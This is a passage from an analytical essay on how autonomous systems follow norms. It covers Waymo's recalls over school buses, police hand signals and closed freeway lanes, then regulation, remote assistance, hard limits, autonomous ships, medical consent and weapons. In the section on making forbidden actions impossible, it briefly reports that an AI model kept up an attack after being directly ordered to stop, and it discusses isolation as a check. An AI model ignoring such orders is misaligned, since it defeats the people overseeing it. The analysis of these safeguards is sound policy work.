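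AutoSpies infers that the car did not retain the officer's order once the officer was out of sight. That is the simplest explanation, but the software might instead have retained the order and given it too little weight when the junction looked empty. Better memory would address the first fault, while the second calls for a change in how the software ranks the order against other considerations.

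A car that remembered every order indefinitely would instead block the junction, waiting for an officer who had already finished and left. A human driver can tell that an order has lapsed from signs such as the traffic lights coming back on or the patrol car driving away. Programmers have to decide which signs are enough, and how long the car should wait if there aren't any.

Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. It filed the recall on 19 November, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the update was meant to help the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency workers at junctions. The repair took about three times as long as the one for school buses, perhaps because the fault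 was harder to fix. Waymo and NHTSA had also been discussing how driverless taxis should handle manual traffic control in general, according to AutoSpies.

It is too early to know whether this repair worked. The filing describes one collision, so a month without another is no evidence of success.

### Roadworks and a moving roadblock

Road crews close a motorway lane with signs and a line of cones. Drivers must stay out of the lane for the whole length of the closure, even where a car could fit between two cones.

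Waymo began carrying passengers on American freeways in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in spring 2026 when its cars drove into roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs closing a slip road and entered planned construction zones. Around San Francisco on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger that month, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead, then felt the car speed up and told his fiancée they were going to die.

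Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are very different faults. In the first, the car detects the cones but wrongly treats crossing them as the lesser danger, while in the second it doesn't recognise the closure and so can't weigh it against other hazards.

Waymo's fix addressed both. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. The company had taken its cars off freeways after the May events and began to return them on 25 June. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

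Waymo's next filing lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, where crews were working.

The next day a Waymo had to follow a rule that no cones or signs marked. Debris had fallen on Interstate 280, and the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its patrol cars while officers cleared it. Californians call this a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo reached the line of vehicles and started looking for a way round. It edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. An officer swerved into the gap to close it, and the Waymo eventually returned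 to the line.

The drivers waiting there stayed behind the patrol cars because the officers had plainly emptied the road ahead on purpose. A planner that treats the patrol cars as slow vehicles will rate the same empty road as an excellent place to overtake. The Highway Patrol hadn't been in contact with Waymo, and no map of planned closures could have included this one.

The incident happened on the day Waymo finished its hand-signal update, which was for officers giving commands at junctions. The update evidently didn't cover orders that police give by the way they drive.

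On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all freeways. A spokesman said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV noted that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but it suspended freeway trips in every other state.

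Waymo filed recall 26E086000 over the closed-lane incidents on 19 November, the same day as the recall over hand signals. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy and was running its cars only on ordinary streets.

There were fewer separate mistakes than incidents. All 13 spring incidents happened on three dates, and six of the 11 autumn incidents happened on two dates. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure one after another.

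### Sorting the causes

| Failure | Likely cause | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Wrong ranking, triggered by a false prediction | Waymo's own analysis |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human error in remote assistance | Preliminary federal findings |
| Other school-bus violations | Unknown | Federal investigations still open |
| Hand signal, 8 May 2026 | Lost instruction | Press summaries of Waymo's filing |
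| Closed lanes, April and May 2026 | Unrecognised closure, wrong ranking, or both | Waymo's own analysis |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Not yet explained in public | None |
| Traffic break, 6 November 2026 | Unrecognised improvised rule | Video and a police statement |

Waymo supplied most of these explanations itself. It has the logs and a legal duty to report accurately, but it also has an interest in describing each failure as narrow and already fixed. The NTSB's final report on the Austin school bus incidents should provide an outside check. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects such a report to take 12 to 24 months.

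Few, if any, of these failures came from ignorance of the written rule. Waymo's engineers knew about stop arms, cones and police officers, and had written software for all of them. The cars failed to recognise that a norm applied, to keep applying it, or to rank it correctly against other norms. Language-model agents failed in a similar way when they crossed the road away from a zebra crossing they were able to use, although a driving planner is a very different kind of system.

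The lost instruction is hard to classify as a failure of knowing, noticing, ranking or acting. The car detected the officer and obeyed, but apparently did not treat the instruction as still in force once the evidence for it was gone. Noticing a norm has to include recognizing that it still applies. This matters just as much on a hospital ward, where a nurse's "wait there" to a robot still holds after the nurse has gone behind a curtain.

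The traffic break failure is harder to fix than the others. Engineers can give the software a stored instruction to obey or give construction zones higher priority, because they can describe both in advance. But officers can improvise with whatever is at hand, such as patrol cars, flares, an outstretched arm or a fire engine parked across two lanes, so a fix that covers only swerving patrol cars would miss the other methods.

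Sorting failures by cause also shows that one repair may not be enough to make a system follow a norm. Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rule because of a bad ranking, because of a remote assistant's mistake and, it seems, for reasons still unexplained. Cars could therefore still break the rule even if Waymo fixed the ranking completely.

### Rare defects or a recurring kind of failure

Waymo and its supporters can read these cases as rare defects in an improving system. The cars covered millions of miles a week, and the known breaches number in the dozens. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus case without a complaint, and within eight weeks the company had changed every car, which no authority could do with human drivers. Despite decades of school-bus laws, Austin still records thousands of violations by human drivers each year. The Waymo violations there seem to have stopped. The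 company's crash rate stayed low throughout and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), has been falling.

Critics can reply that these are new examples of an old failure. In each case, a temporary rule closed a road that was normally open, whether a bus driver extended a stop arm, an officer raised a hand, or a crew set down cones. Each time, a car treated the road as open. On this reading, Waymo can fix every known example and its cars will still fail at the next one, because they don't understand how people make and unmake rules on the spot. Arnold and Scheutz's argument about the spirit of a norm would imply much the same.

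The critics' best evidence is that Waymo's cars kept driving in closed freeway lanes after the company tried to fix the problem. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways and changed how the software recognised closures, how it ranked them and how fast the cars drove near them. Within about four months of returning to freeways, cars were driving in closed lanes again, which is hard to explain as an isolated bug. But nobody has published how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after the changes, or how many closures they passed correctly. If they drove ten times as many freeway miles after the changes, 11 incidents would be a large improvement on the earlier 13.

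Some of these failures became known through bus cameras, police officers and passengers with phones, and others through Waymo's own monitoring and recall reports. None of these sources gives the public a count of the times a car waited properly. Selected cases can show that a kind of failure exists and that a particular repair didn't end it, but not how often a car fails when a given rule applies or whether people do better. They also show little about other companies' cars, which may have different weaknesses and less thorough records.

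The critics' reading also calls for caution because people can find something in common among any handful of failures, and "temporary rules" is a broad category. The 12 January case fits it poorly, since the car did stop and a person sent it on. The reading would deserve more confidence if it predicted new failures, such as cars pushing through a funeral procession or ignoring a farmer who holds up a hand while cattle cross.

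So far, the repairs seem to fix the faults that engineers identify, sometimes at the second attempt, but to help little in related situations. Waymo's cars apparently now stop for school buses in Austin. However, the hand-signal update did not help on Interstate 280, and better recognition of roadworks in June did not keep cars out of roadworks in November. If Waymo and NHTSA published how often the cars encountered each kind of temporary rule and how often they broke it, outsiders could see whether the failures were becoming rarer or only changing form.

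## Conditions for using autonomous systems in safety-critical roles

Waymo's repairs mostly dealt with faults its engineers had found. Regulators and operators also need to limit the harm from faults nobody has found yet. They can restrict where a system operates, give it human help, or test it against a human standard. They can also hold a company accountable, remove dangerous options from the system, or adapt its surroundings. Each measure helps with only some failures.

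### Keeping the system out of some situations

In April 2026, California began accepting applications to run driverless heavy lorries, but barred them from most local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. A lorry may use such a road only on a direct route between places such as distribution centres, charging stations and maintenance depots. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the restriction by the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres. Keeping a lorry out of school zones prevents it from misreading a crossing guard there, even if nobody understands what is wrong with its software. Because restrictions don't depend on understanding the failure, the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways before anyone had publicly explained the latest incidents.

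Conditions can change while the vehicle is out. CBS News reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those streets were presumably within the cars' operational design domain until it rained. A new international code for autonomous ships tries to deal with this by requiring systems to detect whether they are still inside their domain. A ship that can't stay within its limits must enter a "fallback state", a safe condition its designers planned in advance. Slowing down may be enough for a ship in open water, but a driverless car usually stops, and it may block an ambulance.

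Regulators also have to decide when to relax a restriction. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. At the human rate in the Insurance Institute's study, 4.06 crashes per million miles, we would expect only 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A fleet with three times that crash rate would still have a 54% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

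Companies must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The DMV asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the argument, but not to submit all the evidence, which it says may be highly technical and voluminous. It can later request more information about particular incidents.

The DMV has also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver takes over. It found that those reports gave little insight into safety, since many takeovers were routine or precautionary. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation stopped the system from driving reliably. This is a reasonable way to filter out uninformative reports, but it may also exclude some of the cases that matter most for norms. If a test driver brakes because the car is about to ignore a police officer, the company may not have to report it, because the equipment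 may be working as its engineers intended.

### Human help at a distance

California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who only advises the car, from a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving. The DMV took both definitions from an engineering standard after companies objected to its earlier draft. It now sets licensing and training requirements for both jobs.

A remote assistant can supply missing knowledge or correct a bad ranking, but only if the car requests help and the assistant has time to answer. A car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so an assistant who takes that long to understand the scene can help only a car that has already stopped.

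A person assisting an autonomous car may give it a wrong answer, as when one told a Waymo that a school bus's signals were off. A company could require two people to agree before it releases a stopped car. If each person wrongly released one car in 100, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly release the same car only once in 10,000 cases. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

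Many cars in a fleet can also need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights and waited for remote confirmation, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). In an invented example, 500 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each answer takes half a minute. If each car needs one answer an hour, about four assistants are busy at a time and nobody waits. Suppose the lights then fail and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can give 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 12.5 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, half a minute being helped and about seven minutes blocking the road while it waits.

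With 50 assistants, most of the waiting would disappear, but more than 40 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, so companies have a reason to employ fewer. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a state bill, SB 1246, that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. The bill's sponsor, Senator Dave Cortese, also wants operators to understand California law as a human driver would. A limit would help with queues, but the right number depends on how many cars are likely to need help at the same time, which can't be estimated from an average day.

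### The careful and competent driver

Most crash comparisons measure automated vehicles against the average human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. British criminal law already holds people to almost the same standard. Driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that.

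Whether a fleet passes could depend on which of the two standards is used. If careful and competent drivers crash half as often as average drivers, Waymo's crash rate in the Insurance Institute's study is 37% lower than theirs, but if they crash a quarter as often, Waymo's rate is 26% higher. Nobody keeps separate crash records for careful and competent drivers, so researchers have to estimate what such a driver would do.

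In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a model for this purpose called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates a person facing a possible collision. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. A crash is very surprising to someone who expects to get home safely, so avoiding surprise includes avoiding crashes.

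ReD predicts what other road users will do and updates its predictions as the scene develops. As surprising evidence builds up, it compares possible responses and chooses to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early when another driver's intentions are unclear. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, focused on when an attentive person would start to react.

Some of ReD's details come from human limitations. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* explains that the model measures a threat partly by "looming", or how fast an object grows in the field of view. Looming helps show how soon a collision will happen. A car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away fills an angle of 0.045 radians. If the gap is closing at 10 metres a second, the angle grows by about 0.011 radians a second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives the time left, about four seconds. ReD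 also takes 0.2 seconds to move its simulated foot between pedals, during which a car going 20 metres a second travels four metres.

The research paper, in *Nature Communications*, compared the model with human drivers in two situations: a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane. The model closely reproduced when people reacted and which manoeuvres they chose. This supports using it as a stand-in for a human driver in those situations, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars perform. In 2022 Waymo reported that NIEON would have avoided 62.5% of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, and that Waymo's own software would have avoided 75%. Waymo's announcement of ReD included no such comparison.

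ReD's main limitation here is that it tests only how well a car avoids collisions. Engadget describes a "traffic norm" filter that identifies unlawful behaviour so the model can plan for it, but planning for someone else's breach is different from deciding whether one's own car should wait for a school bus. A car could match ReD in every emergency and still block a crossing. Waymo expects that researchers could extend the model to cover how road users interact, which would make it more useful for this purpose.

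Waymo also has a stake in the standard regulators use to judge it. Releasing the code for research lets outsiders check it, although the licence excludes commercial use. An independent body could choose the test scenarios, including some with no danger of a crash.

The British Act covers norms beyond safety. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard sensibly does not require perfection, but somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable. One illegal pass in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses might be too many, even though the same rate of slightly crooked stops would hardly matter.

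### Someone to answer for the fleet

Until July 2026, California police could ticket only human drivers for moving violations, so they could not ticket anyone when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explains that the new system holds the manufacturer responsible because "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior."

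An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged violation, its time and place, and the number plate. *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, gives the manufacturer 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV. The manufacturer can contest the allegation, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported critics' complaints that the law didn't specify what would happen after a notice, or if a company failed to pass one on. The DMV's new regulations partly fill the gap by letting the agency limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may operate.

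Those powers probably matter more than fines. San Francisco could already give driverless cars parking tickets, because these don't require a driver. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, cites city figures showing that Waymo received 8,309 between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and had to pay $957,008, or about $115 each. The number rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. Waymo's fleet presumably grew too, so its cars may not have parked any worse, but the fines clearly didn't stop them from parking illegally. A taxi company may accept a $115 fine as a cost of picking people up where they want.

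Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, makes a similar point, according to Speedway Media. He argues that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. The freeway ban shows what such action can look like, and it surely cost Waymo more than a ticket would have.

Holding a company answerable for breaches gives it a reason to rank norms properly when it writes its software, but this works only after somebody spots a breach. The number of notices will also depend on where police officers are. The new regulations require companies to report their mileage, so the DMV will be able to calculate notices per mile, but not per encounter with a stopped bus or a closed lane.

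Britain's Act goes further in separating the company's responsibility from that of the person inside. The company that obtains authorisation for a vehicle is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat who could take over is immune from most driving offences while the system is in control. This avoids blaming them for what the software did, provided that the vehicle gives them enough warning before they have to drive.

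### Making the forbidden action impossible

Some hospital infusion pumps have a hard limit on dose that a nurse can't override. A robot using the pump couldn't exceed that limit either, even if it had misread the chart or decided that speed mattered more than checking. Engineers can limit a software agent similarly by cutting its internet connection or withholding permission to send payments. Programs that check a car's planned manoeuvres against formulas work the same way.

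Unlike training an agent to decline the action, this does not depend on what the agent recognises or how it ranks its goals. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that training an agent on scored behaviour cannot certify that it will comply where nobody is scoring it. In replays, for example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after it was directly ordered not to. Without an internet connection, the original attack could not have reached the real maintainer, as long as the isolation held.

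Removing options from a system works well when engineers can define the actions to rule out. A pump can limit a dose because it can measure it, but it can't measure whether a carer is humiliating a patient. Absolute limits also rule out justified exceptions. A car that could never cross a solid line could not swerve across one to avoid a child. Its designers could allow crossing in emergencies, but the mechanism enforcing the limit would then have to recognise emergencies, and it could make the same mistakes as the driving software.

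Blocking an agent from taking certain actions works best when those actions are nearly always wrong and easy to detect, or when their consequences are too serious to leave to the agent. It also makes the agent less useful, since an office agent that can't send money can't pay an invoice. A company can have the agent prepare the payment and a person release it, but that person has to read what they are approving.

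California uses a version of this for places. During an emergency, an official can send a company a "geofencing" message that identifies an area, and the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it. The cars don't have to work out that a fire engine parked across two lanes means the road is closed. The text of the law on FindLaw applies the two-minute limit to giving the instruction, so the area may take longer to clear. Someone also needs time to send the message. The officers who held back traffic with their patrol cars on Interstate 280 hadn't contacted Waymo.

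### Changing the surroundings, and who pays

A geofencing message simplifies the car's task by giving an emergency official more work. California's law divides the work of such arrangements between companies and public agencies. The company must run a telephone line that is free to public agencies, and a person who knows where its cars are must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a device that lets a nearby official talk to that person, who must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the official move it. If a car has controls that a person at the scene can use, the company must train police and firefighters to use them.

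The public still pays for the firefighters' time. A city with several driverless taxi companies may have to teach its crews several kinds of override and repeat the training when the cars change. The official who sends a geofencing message also has to estimate how long the emergency will last. This work may be a small burden compared with a blocked fire engine, but it exists only because the cars can't respond to the scene as a human driver would.

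Road crews could also help by fitting cones with transmitters that broadcast the edges of a closure. This would help when a car fails to notice the closure, and might have kept some of the Waymos out of roadworks. But small contractors would have to buy and maintain the equipment for the benefit of another company's taxis. If the cars came to depend on the transmitters, a crew whose transmitter had a flat battery would be in more danger than before.

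Hospitals adapt their buildings to delivery robots by widening corridors or connecting lifts to the robots. Some of the extra work for staff is too small for anyone to record. If 200 staff each spend a minute a shift moving things out of a robot's way, the hospital loses over three hours of work. That may be worthwhile if the robot saves a hundred hours of carrying linen, but the staff who clear its way may not be the ones who have less to carry.

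It can be fair to expect people to adapt to autonomous systems. People redesigned streets for ordinary cars, and drivers make allowances for learners and lorries. Adaptation is easier to justify when the company that profits pays for the change, or when the people who adapt also benefit. Neither condition is met when pedestrians have to wait longer at a crossing so that an autonomous taxi company can spend less on software.

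### The ship's master

A taxi company can largely choose which decisions to send to its remote staff, but in some roles, rules require a person to make certain decisions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers large cargo ships that trade internationally. It took effect on 1 July but will remain voluntary for governments for at least two years (IMO, 2026).

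IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires every such ship to have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master can work from a control centre on land, but must be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A master must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

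Under the code, software may write the voyage plan, but can't use or change it until the master has checked and approved it. The code requires this approval even though a computer could largely check the plan against charts. But it allows collision avoidance to be left to the navigation system, which must follow the same collision regulations as a human crew. These include Rule 2's appeal to the ordinary practice of seamen, one of the hardest norms at sea to formalise.

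One good reason for this division is the time available for each decision. A ship can stay in port until someone signs its voyage plan. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each close a gap of three nautical miles in four and a half minutes. That is far longer than a driver has, and it is often long enough for an attentive master to intervene, but not for one who has to be found and told what is happening. The code therefore requires an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

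The case for keeping a ship's master is strongest where the master's duty conflicts with the owner's interests. International law requires masters to help people in danger at sea, even if turning back delays the ship by a day and uses a lot of fuel. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that a remote master can fulfil this duty only if the ship has the equipment to rescue people without a crew. Captain Elsayed, in *MASS*, argues for adequate crewing as a precaution, because safety at sea should not suffer while autonomous ships are being introduced.

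However, a master may be formally responsible for a ship but have little ability to act, which Neves da Luz calls a "capability gap". For example, a poor connection, a confusing display or simultaneous alerts from several ships could prevent the master from responding. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that some of the code's principles can't work in practice. The human element is no longer at the core of a ship's operation if the ship runs without people, and a ship that keeps people involved may not be autonomous as the code uses the term.

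That objection is partly about words, since a ship can steer itself for days and still have someone who can intervene. The capability gap is a practical problem that trials could measure. Neves da Luz suggests testing transfers of command, failing connections and attempts to override the system under time pressure, and studying near misses as well as safe voyages. The IMO has time to do this, since it plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

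### The duty of a doctor or carer

British law gives doctors a duty that is harder to separate from conversation with another person. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. An obstetrician had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. His shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

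A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A language model could probably apply the first part of this test to many common treatments. The second part may depend on something the patient mentioned in passing, for example that she plays the violin and would rather accept more pain than lose feeling in a finger.

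The doctor has a duty to enable the patient to make her own informed choice of treatment. The judgment doesn't deal with AI. A hospital could presumably use a machine to explain the risks, as it might use a leaflet or a video, but the doctor would still need to take reasonable care that the patient had understood what mattered to her.

Carers sometimes have to decide whether to act for someone who may not be able to choose. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to assume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise. An unwise decision doesn't prove that a person lacks capacity. The Act protects a carer who acts without consent only if the carer has taken reasonable steps to assess the person's capacity, and reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the action is in the person's best interests.

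A robot can bring a resident her tablets under these rules. If she pushes them away, it shouldn't decide that she is confused and put them in her tea. The law requires a reasonable belief held by a person, so a robot's estimate that she has a 70% chance of being confused can't replace a carer's assessment. Leaving the decision to a carer also protects her if the robot is more likely to judge her confused when it is running late.

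Human carers also run late, and they may be less patient than a machine after many visits in one day. Requiring a doctor to make every medical decision can also leave people without a decision if there aren't enough doctors. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the picture. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild damage and 90% of those without it.

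The diagnostic device has a narrow task with a result that researchers can check, and the patient can still discuss treatment with a specialist. It is therefore a good reason not to require a person to make every diagnosis. It is less relevant to obtaining consent or responding when someone refuses a tablet, because those decisions depend on finding out what the person wants. Machines could still help with them by reminding a hurried doctor of an alternative or recording what a resident said she wanted.

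### Proportionality in armed conflict

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Those who plan or decide on an attack must make this judgement, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

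Software can help estimate the harm by combining the size of a weapon with a map of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the operation. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable if enemy tanks are going to cross it tonight, but nearly worthless if their commander has just sent them another way. Even with both estimates, someone has to compare civilian lives with a military gain, and the treaty provides no formula for doing so.

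People also disagree about how to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of an international war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to weigh them the same way. It proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. Like the careful and competent driver, this commander is an imagined person who reflects the standards of a profession, but there are no data comparable to crash statistics for testing a machine against this standard.

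The treaty doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and armed forces interpret the human role in different ways. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles once the crew switches them to automatic mode. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so it could sink the ship while the guns waited for approval. The crew instead exercises its judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to use the automatic mode.

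Using autonomous weapons is easier to justify on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, than in a town. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It also recommended limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons could operate, and on what they could attack. Such limits help ensure that the commander's judgement still holds when the weapon attacks. If a weapon circles for six hours before it picks a target, a school that was empty at launch may have filled with families.

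The main argument for requiring a person to judge proportionality is that someone must understand the attack's purpose and answer for the deaths it causes. Opponents of a strict requirement point out that human soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine, which doesn't need to protect its own life, could wait until it was surer of its target. This advantage supports letting machines hold their fire more than it supports letting them decide that an attack is worth the civilian deaths.

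Armed forces could require a person to approve every attack but let the weapon call one off if, for instance, a bus drove into the target area. Soldiers relying on the strike might die if the weapon cancelled it by mistake, so cancelling wouldn't always be the safer error. Letting the weapon cancel would still fit the treaty's requirement that an attack stop when the facts that justified it have changed, and the weapon may be the first to detect the bus.
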